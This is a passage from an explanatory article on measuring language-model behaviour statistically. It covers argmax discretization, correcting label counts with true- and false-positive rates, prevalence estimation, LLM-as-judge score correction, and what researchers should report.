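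The study didn't measure how much argmax added to the skew. The test set-up also affected the result, since the preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers scored photos separately instead of side by side.

They also considered replacing argmax. Choosing the focal point at random, in proportion to the scores, would give other people in a photo a chance of being the focus, but the same photo would get different crops. Averaging the points would summarize the scores well, but it could center the crop on the empty space between two people. Twitter decided that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people", and in May 2021 it began showing photos with standard proportions in full to all users.

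Whether argmax distorts a total therefore depends on the claim. The bank's system does approve every applicant, so the skew in its decisions is real. But it would be false to say the model is certain that every applicant will repay, because the skew in its apparent beliefs comes only from the readout. Likewise, the cropping results accurately describe which faces the software chose, but they would greatly exaggerate the difference between two people's nearly equal scores.

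Claims about the outputs users see still need to be tested with the settings users get. If a researcher tests a chat model at temperature 0 and the public version samples at temperature 1, the researcher may record "yes" in 100 of 100 runs when users would get it in about 70. A count of outputs also doesn't measure how much harm they do. Yee and colleagues point out that choosing one person over another means something different in a photo of software engineers than in a photo of criminals.

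### Correcting a count of labels

Many studies use a model to measure something other than the model itself. Researchers have it label news articles, social media posts or other models' answers, and then count the labels. They want the true share of items in a category, so they need to know how often the model wrongly includes an item and how often it wrongly leaves one out.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of items in the category that the model labels correctly. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other items that it puts in the category by mistake. If p is the true share, the model's labels come from two sources:

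observed share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives the adjusted count:

p = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) derived this correction for machine-learning classifiers. Rogan and Gladen had published the same formula for medical screening tests in 1978.

Suppose a model labels 30% of posts as hostile. A check against posts that people have already labelled shows that it catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The corrected share is

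(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%

In a set of 1,000 posts, 250 would be hostile. The model would catch 225 of them and wrongly flag 75 of the other 750, for a total of 300 flagged posts.

More data don't remove this error. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a town where 100 of 1,000 houses have panels, it finds 98 of them and adds 27 false alarms, so it counts 125. In a city ten times larger, it counts 1,250 instead of 1,000.

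With fixed error rates, the raw count is correct only when the true share equals FPR / (1 − TPR + FPR). It is too high when the true share is below that value and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models that grade other models' answers. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, it overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. A raw score of 30% from this judge corrects to zero, because a model that got every answer wrong would receive that score.

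The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. An error of one point in the observed share becomes 1.25 points when the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and 10 points when they are 0.6 and 0.5. The rates are estimates too. For the judge just described and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-labelled answers, no matter how many the judge labels.

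### Rare categories

Although argmax tends to erase rare options from a model's own answers, as it did with the winning lottery ticket, labelling errors often inflate rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. Suppose 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a rule, and the labeller has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. Out of a million views, it catches 900 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 999 other views. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true one, even though about 99.9% of the labels are correct.

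The adjusted count fixes this in theory, but such a low FPR is hard to estimate. People who check 1,000 harmless items should expect one false alarm. About 37% of the time they will find none, estimate the FPR as zero and leave the excess in place. About 26% of the time they will find two or more, and the formula will then give a negative share, which Forman's method raises to zero. Checking a rare category therefore takes far more labelled items than checking a common one.

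Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, they correct it once the estimated false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. They estimate the error rates on items drawn the same way as the daily sample, because the model may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than others.

### Averaging the probabilities instead

A researcher can estimate how common a category is by averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels. The average is right if the probabilities are calibrated for the items in question. Forman called this approach "ill-conceived" because probabilities that are calibrated where a category is common become too high where it is rare.

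Suppose half of the posts in a labelled sample are hostile, and the classifier again has rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Of the posts it flags, 90% are hostile, and of the others, 10% are. A calibrated classifier with no other information would assign exactly those two probabilities. It then reads a new set of posts and flags 18% of them. The three estimates are

raw count: 18%

adjusted count: (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%

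average probability: 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 24.4%

If the error rates have stayed the same, the adjusted count is right and the average is even worse than the raw count. But the rates may change, and Card and Smith (2018) argue in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations* that the right method depends on where the labels come from. Some labels, such as the identity of a text's author, exist before the text and shape it. An author's style should stay the same however many documents that author contributes, so the error rates carry over and the adjusted count is suitable.

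Hostility is different, because people judge it by reading the post. The same post should get the same judgment in any collection, so the probabilities should still hold in a new one. If people consider 90% of posts with certain words hostile, and 10% of posts without them, then a collection in which 18% of posts contain those words is 24.4% hostile. Averaging the probabilities gives this figure, while the adjusted count is far too low. Card and Smith argue that most annotation projects in the social sciences are of this kind.

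The classifier's output is identical in both cases, so it can't show which correction to use. Choosing between them requires either an assumption about how the new texts differ from the old ones or a fresh set of labelled texts. Neither correction labels individual items. If a task requires labels as well as a correct total, joint matching of the kind Dong and colleagues used for voters can supply them.

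### Differences between groups

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested these methods on text that experts had labelled. They used a classifier to detect 19 values, such as security and achievement, in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The texts were originally in nine languages, and they ran the classifier on English versions.

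They first varied the cut-off. At 0.5, the classifier found 39% fewer mentions of values than the experts had. Benchmarks for this task rank classifiers by macro-F1, which averages how well they detect each value. The cut-off that maximized macro-F1 produced 28% too many mentions, because this score does not count sentences correctly left unlabelled. They then set a separate cut-off for each value so that, in another sample, the classifier assigned that value as often as the experts did. This brought the total within 1% of the experts' total and left macro-F1 practically unchanged.

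They also compared manifestos with news articles, and each source language with every other. The table shows the total and the typical size of these differences, each divided by the experts' figure, so a value of 1 matches the experts.

| Method | Total mentions | Manifestos against news | Between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, cut-off of 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Count, cut-off tuned for macro-F1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
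| Count, matched cut-offs | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted count, matched cut-offs | 1.04 | 2.56 | 1.60 |

Averaging calibrated probabilities gave exactly the right total but understated the differences between groups. Adjusted counts came close to the right total but greatly exaggerated those differences. One variant made the differences between manifestos and news 3.9 times their true size.

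If a classifier has the same error rates in both groups, raw counts multiply the true difference between them by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), which shrinks it. For example, suppose a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, and the classifier has a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.05. It will find the value in 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences, so the measured difference is 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.

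An adjusted count reverses this shrinkage, but here the error rates differed between manifestos and news. Among sentences that didn't express the value "Universalism: concern", the classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% in manifestos and 2.8% in news. The extra false alarms in manifestos widened the measured gap, which roughly cancelled the shrinkage. Adjusting for shrinkage alone then raised the manifestos' lead to 30.4 points, compared with 10.2 points in the experts' labels. The near-perfect 0.96 for matched cut-offs comes from the same cancellation, which might not happen in another collection of texts.

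The most accurate language comparisons used expert-labelled documents from every group. One such method, prediction-powered inference, measures the classifier's average error on a group's labelled documents and corrects that group's estimate by that amount. Combined with calibrated probabilities, it detected 86% of the language differences that were statistically significant in the experts' labels, compared with 49% for counts with matched cut-offs. About 20 labelled documents per language were enough to beat those counts on the clearest differences.

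Some of this gain may come from learning the experts' labeling habits. Each language had its own team, and the teams found a value in 30% of French and English sentences but in 86% of Hebrew ones. The language results therefore depend on how well each method reproduces the teams' labels as well as how well it measures the texts.

Yeste and Rosso also counted labels from Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from 2024. Its counts of mentions ranged from 54% too low to 86% too high, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, it labelled the value of excitement and novelty more often in news, while the experts had labelled it more often in manifestos. A single run of such a small model is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows why researchers should check the counts from a model's labels before relying on them.

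Unequal error rates can also reverse a comparison between AI models. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right answers from each of two models, but accepts 10% of model A's wrong answers and 40% of model B's, perhaps because B's are more persuasive. If A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, the judge passes 58% of A's answers and 65% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 60% and 69%, which widens B's false lead. Correcting each score with that model's own error rates gives the true 60% and 50%.

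Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using the same correction for two models made the more accurate one appear worse, with apparent confidence, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. For one judge, the difference between the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Lee and colleagues had shown that the adjusted count stays valid when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's case shows that this condition can fail. Checking it requires labelled answers from each model.

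### Why these corrections can't recover a model's credence

All of these methods need true labels for at least some items. For a model's own beliefs, the equivalent of a true label is the credence, which argmax has already discarded. Suppose two models answer "yes" to the same 100 factual questions, one with a credence of 0.51 each time and the other with 0.99. Their recorded answers are identical, so they have the same error rates and would get the same corrected counts. The adjusted count can't be calculated here, because a model that always says "yes" has a TPR and an FPR of 1, which makes the denominator zero.

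When the formula works on factual questions, it estimates how many of the claims are true, which is a fact about the list of questions and not about the model. Questions of opinion have no true answers from which to calculate error rates.

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes and used judge models to label their open-ended replies. It estimated the judges' error rates from replies labelled by hand, then adjusted the count for those errors. The adjusted count is a better count of outputs because it estimates how many replies a human reader would call authoritarian, but it doesn't measure the probability a model gives to any claim.

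A researcher who wants credences therefore has to ask the questions again and use a measure that preserves credences, such as token probabilities, repeated samples at temperature 1, stated probabilities or decisions at several cut-offs. The results will depend on the prompt, as the comparisons of token and stated probabilities showed.

The researcher may not need to repeat every question. Suppose a study recorded 10,000 answers, 80% of them "yes", and the researcher measures the model's probabilities on a random sample of 500 questions. If 79% of the recorded answers in this sample are "yes" and the average credence is 66%, the estimated discretization bias is 13 points. Subtracting this from 80% gives an estimated average credence of about 67% over all 10,000 questions. This follows the logic of prediction-powered inference, with credences in place of expert labels. Any error in the measured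 probabilities carries over into the result.

### What to report

A report should name the quantity it measures. "The model answered 'yes' to 80% of the questions at temperature zero" and "the model's average credence was 67%" can both be true of the same test, while "the model believes 80% of the claims" could mean either. For counts of labelled material, Yeste and Rosso recommend stating how the researchers chose the cut-offs and how many labelled documents they used, and from which groups. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for every model that a judge grades, and how much this difference varies between models.

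Researchers should also choose the readout before they score the results. The Lithuanian survey simulation showed that picking the most favorable readout afterwards can raise a model's ranking even though its probabilities stay the same.

Reporting a second measure alongside the first shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated what share of 168 paid online workers had used a language model to write a summary. Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%, averaging calibrated probabilities gave 35.2%, and an adjusted count gave 35.4%. The choice of method hardly mattered, because the estimates differed by about two points and each had a margin of error of at least five.

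In other studies, the second readout gives a different result. Einwiller and colleagues found substantial agreement with authoritarian statements in all 17 models on psychological questionnaires, but much lower rates when the models responded to realistic writing requests. Correcting for judge errors also left wide confidence intervals. For EuroLLM 9B, the corrected rate on open-ended questionnaire answers was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. Reported alone, the 52% would look precise, and readers might assume that it describes the model's everyday replies.
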